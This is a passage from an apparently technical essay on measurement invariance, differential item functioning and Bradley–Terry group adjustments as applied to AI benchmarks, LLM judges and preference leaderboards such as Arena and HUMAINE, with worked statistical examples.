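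On a scale from 1 to 7, if a group's average rating is 4, the standard deviation can be as large as 3, with half the ratings at each end. If the average is 6.5, it can't exceed √(5.5 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Ratings near the top have less room to vary together, so their loadings may be smaller even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. This is a concern for AI evaluation, where good models may get 6s and 7s on almost everything. Even if the ceiling explains the smaller loadings, the comparison isn't safe, because the ceiling also shrinks the gap between two good models' ratings.

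The two sides also disagree about what a latent variable is. In a reflective model, such as the factor model, quality causes the five ratings, so they should correlate. In a formative model, the ratings make up the total and needn't correlate. Bratt's example is alcohol consumption, which a survey can measure by adding up beer, wine and spirits even if wine drinkers avoid beer. Welzel and colleagues treat the values in their surveys as formative. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that this choice lacks sufficient theoretical justification and ignores how formative models make it harder to check whether an instrument works. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert respond in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration that non-invariance can be an artifact of different group averages.

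The formative view is reasonable for AI responses, since a response can be safe without being clear. An operator could define quality as the average of the five ratings. The factor model would then be the wrong test, but a one-point downward shift in "safe" ratings would still lower the average by 0.2, so the operator would need another way to check each question.

Welzel and colleagues also argue that averaging over a whole country removes most measurement error, and that scores should be judged by how well they relate to other variables. Averaging removes random error, but not a shift that all context-aware evaluators share. Checking whether ratings relate to outcomes, such as whether the user's program ran, is a useful test that a factor model can't replace. But Bratt reports that two groups of critics, including Meuleman and colleagues, gave examples in which relying on such relationships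 alone led to biased measurements.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), whom Bratt cites among the critics, argue that statistical tests of invariance can't replace the harder work of showing that questions are equivalent in meaning. On this view, a question that works differently across contexts isn't necessarily faulty, and discarding it may remove part of what the evaluation is supposed to measure. If the user has hypertension, for example, "safe" may have fallen because context-aware evaluators noticed a danger that the others couldn't see. Removing "safe" would then hide the kind of difference that describing the user was meant to reveal. The factor model shows that this question has changed, but somebody has to read the responses to find out whether the change is an error.

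Bratt tested how much the dispute matters in practice, using answers about trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries. For political trust, between 20% and 41% of the loadings and intercepts differed across countries, depending on the survey round. Even so, simple country averages correlated at 0.983 or higher with scores from the alignment method. However, the confidence intervals around the simple averages were too narrow, which made the countries look more clearly separated than they were.

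This is reassuring for broad comparisons, but less so for leaderboards. If model scores have a standard deviation of 70 points, as in the 2025 Arena data, a correlation of 0.99 still leaves typical discrepancies of about 10 points, more than the gap between Arena's top two models.

Some of Bratt's data were probably not comparable. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one survey round replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people completed alone, and people may be more willing to admit low trust when no interviewer is present. Bratt used this change to examine whether invariance tests detect a known problem, and concluded that passing them doesn't guarantee comparability. A change that lowers all the answers about trust together would look like a real loss of trust, just as general strictness looks like lower quality in the five ratings.

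### What researchers have tested on AI

The clearest applications to AI concern personality tests, in which the language model answers the questions instead of rating responses. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item test of five personality traits, such as extraversion. They had each model play 100 personas to create variation. People's answers form five distinct groups that match the traits, but none of the models' answers did.

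People's answers don't fit the simplest versions of the model well either. People and language models differ most clearly in a version that divides each trait into three facets, where people reached a CFI of 0.90 and no language model exceeded 0.61. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree brought the human data to an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit, but the software couldn't find a solution for any language model. Configural invariance therefore failed, so Sühr and colleagues couldn't compare loadings and intercepts between people and language models.

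The personas may be partly responsible, since they consisted of a few short statements, such as one about loving hiking, and gave a model little basis for answering sixty questions as a consistent person would. But in a separate test without personas, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 agreed with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted, more often than almost anyone in a sample of about a million people. GPT-4 did so less often, and was within the normal human range.

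Standard reliability scores didn't reveal the failure. Cronbach's alpha, which rises when answers to related questions agree, was at least 0.90 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for people. So even if an LLM judge answers a rubric's questions consistently, the rubric may measure something different than it does with human evaluators.

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, for example, a question about being inventive had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. The trait therefore accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers to that question and 6% in GPT-4's. The runs had no personas and differed only through randomness in the model's output. 18 of the 60 questions had to be dropped because GPT-4 always gave the same answer. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether repeated runs of one model form a population.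 Both studies used models from 2023, so their loadings may not apply to current ones.

*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, is closer to the problem of user context. It treats 6,005 ways of formatting a prompt as the groups and analyses how five open-weight language models perform under each. Scores depended strongly on the format, and some models were more sensitive than others. The thesis notes that a new format can change both how hard a task is and how capable the model is, a difficulty that doesn't arise with human groups. A description of the user can similarly change both how evaluators judge and which response is better.

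These studies analyse test answers and task performance, so they don't show whether several ratings of a response are related to each other in the same way with and without user context. The experiment by Malaviya and colleagues can't show this either, because only the evaluators who saw the context filled in the checklist. Comparing the two conditions with factor analysis requires evaluators in both to answer the same questions.

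## Finding the prompts and questions that behave differently

Factor analysis fits all the questions at once and needs evaluators to answer several of them about each response. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) check one item at a time and work well with yes-or-no answers. DIF occurs when people in different groups have about the same knowledge and skill but perform very differently on a question (Zieky, 2003, *A DIF Primer*). Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing company, uses DIF tests to screen its exam questions. In AI evaluation, the item can be a question evaluators answer about a response, such as "Is this response safe?", or a benchmark prompt that AI models answer.

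### Comparing like with like

A gap between two groups is impact, rather than DIF, when it comes entirely from a difference in what the item measures. Suppose evaluators call 60% of low-quality responses and 90% of high-quality responses safe, whether or not they know about the user. If context-blind evaluators receive 20 low-quality and 80 high-quality responses, they will call 84 of them safe. If context-aware evaluators receive 80 low-quality and 20 high-quality responses, they will call 66 safe. This 18-point gap is impact because the context-blind group saw better responses, and both groups judge responses of the same quality in the same way.

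Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* shows the difference with real data from a 31-question maths test. On one question, 36% of male students and 30% of female students gave the right answer, but among students with similar total scores the gap was small enough to be chance. On another, the figures were 28% and 16%, and among students with similar scores the odds of a correct answer were still almost 1.9 times as high for male students as for female students.

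### The Mantel–Haenszel method

The Mantel–Haenszel method, from medical statistics, compares the groups within each quality level and then combines the results. In a hypothetical experiment, 100 context-blind and 100 context-aware evaluators each judge whether one response is safe. The analyst sorts the responses into low and high quality by their ratings on other questions, such as accuracy and clarity.

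| Quality of the response | Context-blind, yes to no | Context-aware, yes to no | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 to 20 | 20 to 30 | 2.25 |
| High | 45 to 5 | 40 to 10 | 2.25 |

For low-quality responses, the odds of a "yes" are 1.5 among context-blind evaluators and 0.67 among context-aware evaluators, so the odds ratio is 2.25. For high-quality responses the odds are 9 and 4, which gives the same ratio. The common odds ratio is

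α = Σ(*AD*/*N*) / Σ(*BC*/*N*)

where *A* and *B* are the context-blind "yes" and "no" answers at one level of quality, *C* and *D* are the context-aware ones, and *N* is the number of answers at that level. Here it is (9 + 4.5) / (4 + 2) = 2.25.

ETS converts this ratio to its delta scale by multiplying the natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives about −1.9. The minus sign means that context-aware evaluators are less likely to say "yes" to responses of similar quality. Zieky describes three classes of DIF:

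| Class | Size of delta, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|
| A (little or none) | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B (small to moderate) | Everything between A and C |
| C (large) | At least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

A question with a delta of 1.9 from only 200 answers falls in class B, although the delta is large enough for class C. Its standard error is about 0.79, so the estimate is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is significant. But it is only 1.15 standard errors beyond 1, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64. With the same percentages and about twice as many answers, the question would move to class C.

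ETS prefers class A questions when it assembles a test. It allows a class C question only if the test needs it, a reviewer agrees, and the cause of the DIF doesn't appear unfair. The size requirement also limits false alarms. A 5% significance test alone would flag about 50 prompts in a benchmark of 1,000 sound ones. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when a test flags only about 5% of its items, a sizeable share of the flags may be false.

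### When the effect depends on quality

Logistic regression can test whether the gap between the groups changes with quality:

logit P(yes) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × quality + β<sub>2</sub> × group + β<sub>3</sub> × quality × group

The analyst fits the equation with quality alone, then adds the group term, then the product of quality and group. If the group term improves the fit but the product does not, the item has uniform DIF, meaning one group's log-odds of saying "yes" are higher by the same amount at every level of quality. If the product improves the fit, the DIF is non-uniform. With high quality and context-aware coded as 1 and the alternatives as 0, the table gives β<sub>2</sub> = −0.81 (−ln 2.25) and β<sub>3</sub> = 0.

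If the answers for high-quality responses change so that 35 of 50 context-blind and 44 of 50 context-aware evaluators say "yes", context-aware evaluators are still stricter about weak responses but are now more generous about good ones. The two effects nearly cancel in the Mantel–Haenszel calculation, which gives an odds ratio of 1.05 and puts the question in class A. Logistic regression, however, gives β<sub>3</sub> = 1.96, almost three standard errors from zero. Stata's *DIF — Introduction to differential item functioning* explains that Mantel–Haenszel is formally a test of uniform DIF and detects non-uniform DIF only in some cases.

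In this second version, learning about the user made evaluators better at telling good responses from bad ones. The question has DIF, but an operator who dropped it for that reason would lose one of the benefits of describing the user.

### Comparing item parameters

Item response theory (IRT) extends the Rasch model. A common version is

logit P(correct) = *a*(θ − *b*)

where θ is the ability of the person or AI model taking the test, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates strong test takers from weak ones. In the Rasch model, *a* is the same for every item. A difference in *b* between groups is uniform DIF, and a difference in *a* is non-uniform DIF. Stata's example of uniform DIF is an item that members of one group answer correctly 73% of the time and equally able members of another group 50% of the time, a gap of one logit.

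An analyst can't fit the model to each group separately and compare the difficulties directly, because the software usually sets each group's average ability to zero, just as leaderboard operators fix an arbitrary zero for their scores. If one group is half a unit more able, every item will look half a unit easier for that group. Briggs points out that this is impact disguised as DIF. To put both groups on one scale, the analyst needs anchors, which are items assumed to work the same way in both.

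### Choosing anchors

All three methods rely on sound items to find the unsound ones. Suppose context-aware evaluators also become stricter about relevance, and the analyst matches responses by their relevance ratings. A response with a given matching score will then be truly better in the context-aware condition than one with the same score in the context-blind condition, so sound questions, such as the one about clarity, will seem to favor context-aware evaluators.

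The usual remedy is purification. ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes the flagged questions from the matching score, and runs the analysis again. Briggs describes a program, lordif, that repeats a similar cycle until the list of flagged questions stops changing. Purification works when most questions are sound, but like the factor model, it can't detect a bias that all the questions share.

Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025) point out in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* that, as with partial invariance, the answers fit more than one explanation even when some items are sound. If context-aware ratings fall by the same amount on six of ten questions, most automatic methods will select the explanation that the responses were worse and evaluators became more lenient on the other four questions, because it involves four changed items instead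 of six.

AI evaluations can show the same responses in both conditions, which rules out worse responses as the reason for lower scores. The analyst still has to decide whether evaluators became stricter or the responses suit the described users less well.

With many groups, checking every pair separately takes a lot of data. Penalised methods fit all the groups together and subtract a penalty from the fit for each difference between their item parameters, so a small difference remains in the model only if the data clearly support it. Older versions compare every group with one reference group, often the largest. Lyu and colleagues instead penalise differences between all pairs of groups. They cap the penalty because an uncapped one also shrinks large, real differences.

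In their example, an item's estimated difficulties in four groups are 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0. With the first group as the reference, the absolute differences add up to 0.2. Across all six pairs of groups they add up to 0.6, so the method is more likely to set all four difficulties equal and use the item as an anchor.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten groups of 500 people and ten items, four of which had DIF. The method found 91% of the true differences in difficulty between pairs of groups and falsely flagged 6% of the comparisons with no true difference. Without the cap, it found 95% but falsely flagged 28%. The method found only 35% of the true differences in discrimination. In a preference evaluation with many small user groups, it would therefore probably detect shifts in strictness much more reliably than changes in how well a question separates good responses from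 bad ones.

### Translated benchmarks

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied DIF testing to translated benchmarks, treating AI models as the test takers and language versions as the groups. About 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered 250 maths word problems in 11 languages and 400 exam-style knowledge questions in seven. The researchers fitted a Rasch model to each version and compared each question's difficulty with its difficulty in English.

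Their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank changed least across languages, including 63 of the 250 maths problems. An average of 48% of the other 187 maths problems had significant DIF relative to English, which would be about 36% of all 250 if none of the anchors had DIF. An average of 32% of the tested knowledge questions had significant DIF, ranging from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili.

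This choice of anchors assumes that questions keeping their rank also keep their difficulty. Suppose translation into Swahili makes long word problems one logit harder and leaves short ones unchanged. With short problems as anchors, the long ones would appear harder in Swahili, but with long problems as anchors, the short ones would appear easier instead. The models' answers would be the same in both cases, so someone would have to read the translations to tell which problems had changed.

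The results cast some doubt on the assumption, because a fairly stable order of difficulty evidently doesn't guarantee stable difficulty. Questions in science, technology, engineering and maths had the highest DIF rate of the six subject areas, at 45%, while the humanities had the lowest, at 24%. Yet Dhar and colleagues consider science questions more reliable across languages because their order of difficulty varied less.

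The Rasch model may also have produced some false DIF, because it assumes that all questions have the same discrimination. A model with a separate discrimination for each question fitted every part of the data better. If a question has twice the usual discrimination and an AI model is one logit less able in Swahili, its log-odds of answering correctly fall by two logits. Under the Rasch model, one of these logits counts as lower ability and the other as a harder question. Many open models also descend from the same few base models, so 100 of them provide less independent evidence than 100 people would. The DIF rates are therefore probably too high, although the average shift of 1.1 logits in the maths problems is much larger than chance would normally produce.

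Despite this DIF, the rankings were fairly stable. Dhar and colleagues used data from one language to select half the questions, then ranked the models on those questions in another language. The typical correlation with the ranking on all the questions in that second language was 0.95 for maths and 0.88 for knowledge. As with the stricter "safe" ratings, a shift that affects every model need not change their order.

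### Questions that separate chatbots from students

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski et al., 2026) compared six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with students on two multiple-choice tests. One was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 students had taken, and the other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam that more than 4,800 people had taken. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. For each question, the researchers matched chatbots and people by their score on all the other questions.

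Logistic regression flagged ten questions in each test, while Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 in chemistry and 29 in the entrance exam. To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with random samples of the human test takers in place of the chatbots. In these runs, logistic regression never flagged a question in the entrance exam. In chemistry it flagged three questions in more than 10% of the runs, and all three correlated very weakly with the rest of the test. They therefore recommend logistic regression, restricted to questions that correlate at 0.2 or more with the rest of the test.

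They also conclude that Mantel–Haenszel is too noisy, but their check doesn't support this well. In the entrance exam, the method flagged a question about 3% of the time when there was no difference to find, which is less than the 5% the significance test allows. The bigger problem is that 20 runs of one chatbot resemble each other much more than 20 students do. Random samples of students don't reproduce this similarity, so the check can't show how many false alarms the similarity causes with either method.

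Some differences are so large that they are probably real. On a question about the conservation of matter, chatbots were right 98% of the time and students 48%. On two questions that involved interpreting diagrams of solutions, chatbots were right 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 92% and 97% for students. Two chemistry experts concluded that chatbots avoid common student misconceptions but have trouble with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew which group each question favored and didn't check whether the unflagged questions had the same features.

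### Why DIF isn't always a fault

An item may show DIF because it requires a second ability that belongs in the test. Zieky's example is a maths test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching people by total score mostly matches them on algebra, so if one group knows more geometry, the geometry questions will show DIF even though they are fair. Fairness also depends on the purpose of the test. Women taking a nursing exam may find a question about breast cancer easier than men with the same score do. The question is fair if every nurse should know the answer, but it may be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

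In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) found this pattern on a large scale. They trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 school test questions in English and maths. The predictions explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, and 4% to 20% for seven other comparisons, such as students with and without disabilities. Some of the words most strongly associated with DIF were noise, such as "a" and "two", but many were part of the subject being tested, such as "summarize" and "equation". Girls may be better at writing than boys with the same total score, in which case removing questions that ask for a summary would take writing out of a test that is supposed to include it.

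AI benchmarks also mix abilities. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, applies a form of IRT that scores each AI model on several abilities instead of one. Ai2 used results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method found two main abilities without using information about each benchmark's purpose, and Ai2 identified them as general reasoning and safety.

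BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, is usually counted as a safety benchmark. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias but also requires keeping track of who did what. If an analyst matched models on safety alone, those with stronger reasoning would do better on this question, and it could show DIF between strong and weak reasoners. That difference is a fault if the score should reflect only a model's willingness to avoid stereotypes, but not if it should show whether the model treats people fairly in situations it has to work out.

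Ai2 found a similar mixture within WildJailbreak. Scores on its 2,000 harmful prompts mostly reflect safety, while scores on its 250 harmless prompts, which test whether a model refuses too often, reflect reasoning more than safety. However, the abilities that such an analysis finds depend on which benchmarks it includes. With more benchmarks on medicine or law, for example, the second ability might have been something other than safety. All the models also date from March 2025 or earlier.

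Removing every item with DIF can also change which model ranks higher. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for DIF between model families, such as Qwen and Llama, in five benchmarks. They kept the half of each benchmark with the least DIF, balanced by topic and difficulty. To avoid choosing items that suited the models they were ranking, they used models from one set of developers to select the items and ranked models from another set.

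Ranking models on only the low-DIF half of each benchmark hardly changed the overall order, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But on four of the five benchmarks, it reversed the order of 31% to 47% of pairs of models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other. Random halves with the same balance of topics and difficulty reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the low-DIF half reversed no more pairs than a random half did. No family benefited consistently across the benchmarks.

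Zheng and Yang caution that the low-DIF half isn't necessarily a better measure and that their results don't justify deleting the other items. They also asked two language models to label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar items with less DIF, without telling the models which were which. None of ten content features, such as whether an item involved space or time, reliably distinguished the two sets. This blind comparison is a stricter test than the chemistry experts' review, and it shows how hard it can be to find out why an item behaves differently.

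### The case for publishing item-level data

DIF tests need the result for every item, but AI evaluations often publish only total scores. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that developers of evaluations should release the items, the responses and the score for each response. Its best example is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles that ask, for instance, which animal Emily is afraid of. The puzzles fell into clusters according to the animal in the correct answer, a pattern that an average score would have hidden. Some models apparently tended to pick certain animals, perhaps because it makes sense to be afraid of wolves, so their scores didn't depend on deduction alone.

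Jiang and colleagues also created OpenEval, a public collection of more than 8 million item-level responses. For evaluations of LLM judges, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice questions, some of which ask the model to pick the better of two responses.

The main objection to releasing items is that developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores meaningless. Jiang and colleagues reply, correctly, that openness lets more researchers detect this contamination, but detecting it doesn't make the benchmark usable again. Publishing the scores with item numbers and keeping the text private would partly solve the problem. This is enough for a Mantel–Haenszel test, although outsiders couldn't read a flagged item to judge whether its DIF is a fault. Ai2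 points out that someone could also use item-level results to remove the most informative safety questions and produce a weaker test that an unsafe model would pass.

Researchers would need to publish more data for a preference evaluation than for a benchmark, because the results also depend on who judged each response and what they knew about the user. To test "Is this response safe?" for DIF, an outside analyst would need each answer, IDs for the response and the anonymized evaluator, the context condition, and that evaluator's answers to the other questions.

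## Testing for group and context differences in pairwise votes

Most preference evaluations collect only votes between two responses, without separate answers about each response. An analyst can still test whether a group or context changes the results by extending the Bradley–Terry model. Each AI model *i* keeps its general strength θ<sub>i</sub> and also gets an adjustment δ<sub>ig</sub> for each group or context *g*:

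logit P(i beats j in g) = (θ<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>ig</sub>) − (θ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jg</sub>)

If every adjustment is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, in which strengths are the same everywhere. The analyst fits the model to the votes with and without the adjustments, then uses a likelihood ratio test to check whether the adjustments improve the fit by more than chance would.

### One pair in two contexts

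Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 context-blind votes and in 42 of 100 context-aware votes. The logits are 0.41 and −0.32, so A's lead falls by 0.73. The standard error of this shift is

√(1/60 + 1/40 + 1/42 + 1/58) = 0.29

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 1.29.

With common strengths, A would have the same chance of winning in both contexts, and the best estimate of that chance is 102 wins out of 200, or 51%. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the sum of each count times the natural log of its ratio to the expected count, which here is 6.5. If context made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 5% of the time and 6.5 about 1% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the context changed the result.

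The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, which they often aren't. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that comparisons by the same person are probably related. In Arena's votes up to August 2024, Bakshi and colleagues found 1.71 times as much variation as independent votes would produce. Dividing 6.5 by 1.71 to correct for this gives 3.8, just short of significance.

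With *K* AI models and *G* contexts, the adjustments add (*K* − 1)(*G* − 1) parameters. For 28 models and two contexts, that is 27 parameters, and the statistic must exceed 40.1 to be significant at the 5% level. If it does, the analyst will want to know which models differ between contexts, but testing 28 models separately at the 5% level would flag one or two by chance. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for a similar problem. The procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results.

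### The number of votes this takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* logits at the 5% level, an evaluation of one closely matched pair needs about

*n* = 8 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

votes in each context. The 8 appears because a logit near even odds has a variance of 4/*n*, and the shift is the difference between two of them.

| Shift (logits) | Points on the chess scale | Example | Votes per context |
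|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69 | 50% to 60% | 390 |
| 0.2 | 35 | 50% to 55% | 1,570 |
| 0.04 | 7 | 50% to 51% | 39,000 |

Arena's top two models were seven points apart in November 2026. An evaluation with only 100 votes per context will miss most shifts that matter on a leaderboard, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that context makes no difference.

Bradley–Terry reduces the number of votes needed to compare many AI models, because votes against shared opponents also help to measure the gap between two models. With 28 closely matched models and votes spread evenly over all 378 pairs, about 42,000 votes per context would measure any one gap as precisely as 1,570 direct votes. HUMAINE's 119,890 judgments come from about 24,000 comparisons, each with five questions, and that total is spread across all its demographic groups.

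### Changes that cancel out

Votes depend only on differences in how evaluators rate the AI models. If context-aware evaluators think every response is worse by the same amount, all the adjustments for that context fall equally, and the change cancels out of the equation. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, an analyst can't add an evaluator's age to the equation by itself, only its effect on particular models, such as an extra advantage for Magistral Medium among younger people.

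Arena's "both are bad" votes contain some information about the overall level, but analysts often drop them, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* does. Another solution is to collect ratings as well. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) fits votes and ratings together, so the ratings can place responses on an absolute scale. But ratings also depend on how strict each evaluator is, and those differences mostly cancel out in votes.

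The anchor problem for questions also arises for AI models, so it can be unclear which model changed. Suppose the strengths of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0 in the context-blind condition, and that in the context-aware condition A and B are equal, both 0.5 above C. If C is fixed at zero, A fell by 0.5 and B stayed the same. If A is fixed at zero, B and C both rose by 0.5. If the strengths have to sum to zero, as in *What Wins a Vote?*, A fell by 0.33 and the other two rose by 0.17. All three descriptions predict the same votes. The overall likelihood ratio test gives the same result in each case, but the result of a test of B's adjustment alone depends on the constraint.

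### Adjustments for models and for prompts

A significant adjustment for an AI model shows that its relative strength depends on the context, but not why. Differences in users' needs, in their values or in how they interpret the question can each produce such an adjustment.

It also isn't quite the counterpart of DIF, because the items on a leaderboard are the prompts. An analyst looking for DIF should therefore ask whether particular prompts behave differently once the overall shift is taken into account. For one pair of AI models, the equation is

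logit P(A beats B on prompt p in g) = β<sub>p</sub> + δ<sub>g</sub> + κ<sub>pg</sub>

where β<sub>p</sub> is A's context-blind lead on the prompt, δ<sub>g</sub> is the average shift in context *g*, and κ<sub>pg</sub> is the additional shift on that prompt. These terms describe A's lead, because a prompt that is equally hard for both models has no effect on the vote.

Suppose half the votes in the example concern health and half concern travel, and A wins 30 of 50 context-blind votes on each topic. Its 42 context-aware wins could be 21 on each topic, or 30 on travel and 12 on health. The adjustment for the AI models is about the same either way, but in the second case A's lead doesn't change on travel and falls by 1.56 logits on health. The difference between the topics is 2.6 standard errors. The analyst can then read the health responses, which may show that A gave advice that didn't suit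 the users described. If so, the prompts worked as they should.

This analysis requires votes from both contexts on the same prompts or at least the same topics. Measuring the additional shift on a single prompt takes about as many votes as measuring the overall shift for one pair, so grouping prompts by topic is usually more realistic.

### HUMAINE's equations

Petrova and colleagues use group adjustments in HUMAINE, with extra terms for ties. For each question, they add up an AI model's adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics:

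u<sub>i</sub> = u<sub>i</sub><sup>age</sup> + u<sub>i</sub><sup>ethnicity</sup> + u<sub>i</sub><sup>politics</sup>

If one of these is unknown for a participant, its adjustment is zero. The advantage of AI model *i* over *j* is then

η = (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>) + (u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of the three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The advantage determines the probability of each outcome:

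P(i wins) = e<sup>η</sup> / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(j wins) = e<sup>−η</sup> / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. ν (nu) reflects how readily people call a tie on that question. When two AI models are evenly matched, the share of ties is ν / (2 + ν). A ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties, the rate on the overall winner question. A ν of 3.7 gives 65%, the rate on trust, ethics and safety. Among decisive votes, the odds that *i* wins are e<sup>2η</sup>, so without ties this is the Bradley–Terry model with a logit of 2η.

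The adjustments for the groups within a trait, such as age, have the form

u<sub>ig</sub> = τ × (r<sub>ig</sub> − average of r<sub>i</sub> over the groups)

Each *r* has a standard normal prior distribution, and subtracting the average makes an AI model's adjustments sum to zero across the groups. The scale τ (tau) is the same for all AI models and is estimated from the data separately for each trait and question. A small τ pulls every adjustment toward zero. The prior mean of τ is 1/12. At that value, age would typically change the logit between two AI models by only about 0.1 among decisive votes.

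Finally, Petrova and colleagues weight the adjustments by each group's census share *w*:

θ<sub>i</sub><sup>population</sup> = θ<sub>i</sub> + (Σ w<sub>g</sub> u<sub>ig</sub>) / √3

The sum is over all groups in the three traits. An AI model's leaderboard score is its expected total from one comparison with each of the other 27 models, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

This approach mainly helps by separating the effects of traits that occur together. If younger participants were more often Democrats, for example, rankings calculated separately by age would mix the effects of age and politics. The hierarchical model estimates both effects jointly, but it assumes they are additive, so it has no term for a preference found only among young Republicans.

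Estimating the adjustments is not a significance test. The prior keeps τ above zero, so a positive estimate isn't by itself evidence of a group difference. To test for one, an analyst would have to compare the model with a version that has no adjustments, for instance by checking which predicts new votes better.

Age differences in how people use ties could also affect the age results. Ties on the overall winner rise from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest, but ν is the same for every age group. The equations can therefore produce more ties among older people only by shrinking the gaps between the AI models in that group, which may account for some of the estimated age effect. But shrinking all the gaps wouldn't reorder the models, so it is unlikely to explain why Magistral Medium ranks higher among younger people.

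HUMAINE's equations also treat the five questions separately. They can show that older people prefer different AI models on communication style than younger people do, but they don't test whether communication style is related to the other qualities in the same way at every age. Testing that requires analyzing each participant's answers jointly, as factor models do.

### Searching for the groups

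HUMAINE's analysts chose the age groups in advance. If preferences actually change at 45, a group from 35 to 54 will blur the difference. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, introduced a method that finds the groups from the data. It builds a tree in four steps:

1. Fit one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's votes.
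2. Test whether the strengths are stable across each recorded trait, such as age or gender.
3. If they aren't, split the people by the trait with the strongest instability, at the point that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat the process within each new group until no trait shows significant instability or the groups become too small.

The stability test compares each person's choices with the predictions of the common fit. If the fit predicts that someone will choose an option three times and they choose it five times, the deviation is +2. To test for an effect of age, the analyst sorts people by age and keeps a running total of their deviations. If age doesn't matter, the total fluctuates around zero. If people under 50 like the option more than people over 50 do, the total rises until about age 50 and then falls. The method corrects for testing several traits at once and doesn't have to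 refit the strengths for each trait.

In the study's first example, 192 people compared photos of the six finalists in a German modeling show and said which woman in each pair was more attractive. The tree split the sample at age 52, then split the younger people by whether they had watched the season regularly, and split those who hadn't by gender. Younger regular viewers strongly preferred one finalist, Hana, who was much less popular among people over 52. Dividing people at age 30, as the researchers did when recruiting, would have missed the best cut point.

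In the second example, 303 business students in Vienna compared six European universities for a semester abroad. Cattelan analysed the same data by choosing the adjustments in advance, one for each language and the matching university, and found that good French made Paris more attractive and good Italian did the same for Milan. The tree showed that languages matter without anyone specifying which university each would affect. It also picked out students with both good Italian and good Spanish, who preferred Barcelona to London by odds of about two to one. But there were only eight of these students, so this result is much less certain than the diagram makes it look.

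Strobl and colleagues recommend a stricter significance level for very large samples and a larger minimum group size when there are many options to rank. On an AI leaderboard with a million votes, almost any trait would produce a significant split, and a group of eight voters could never support a ranking of 28 models. *Detecting parameter heterogeneity in psychometric models by means of model-based recursive partitioning* (Strobl, Zeileis and colleagues, 2025) adds checks for whether the same splits appear when the analyst resamples the data and whether the differences are large enough to matter in practice.

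The method can divide tasks instead of people. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) uses it to find kinds of datasets on which recommendation algorithms rank differently. For some datasets, the ranking depended mainly on the number of users and interactions. An AI evaluation could use the method to look for kinds of prompts, or facts about the user, that change the ranking of chatbots.

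A tree can find only differences associated with recorded traits. It couldn't find an age difference in Arena's 2025 votes, for example, because age wasn't recorded. Latent class models can look for groups even when no traits are recorded, but the analyst then has to work out who belongs to them.

### Comparing responses on several qualities

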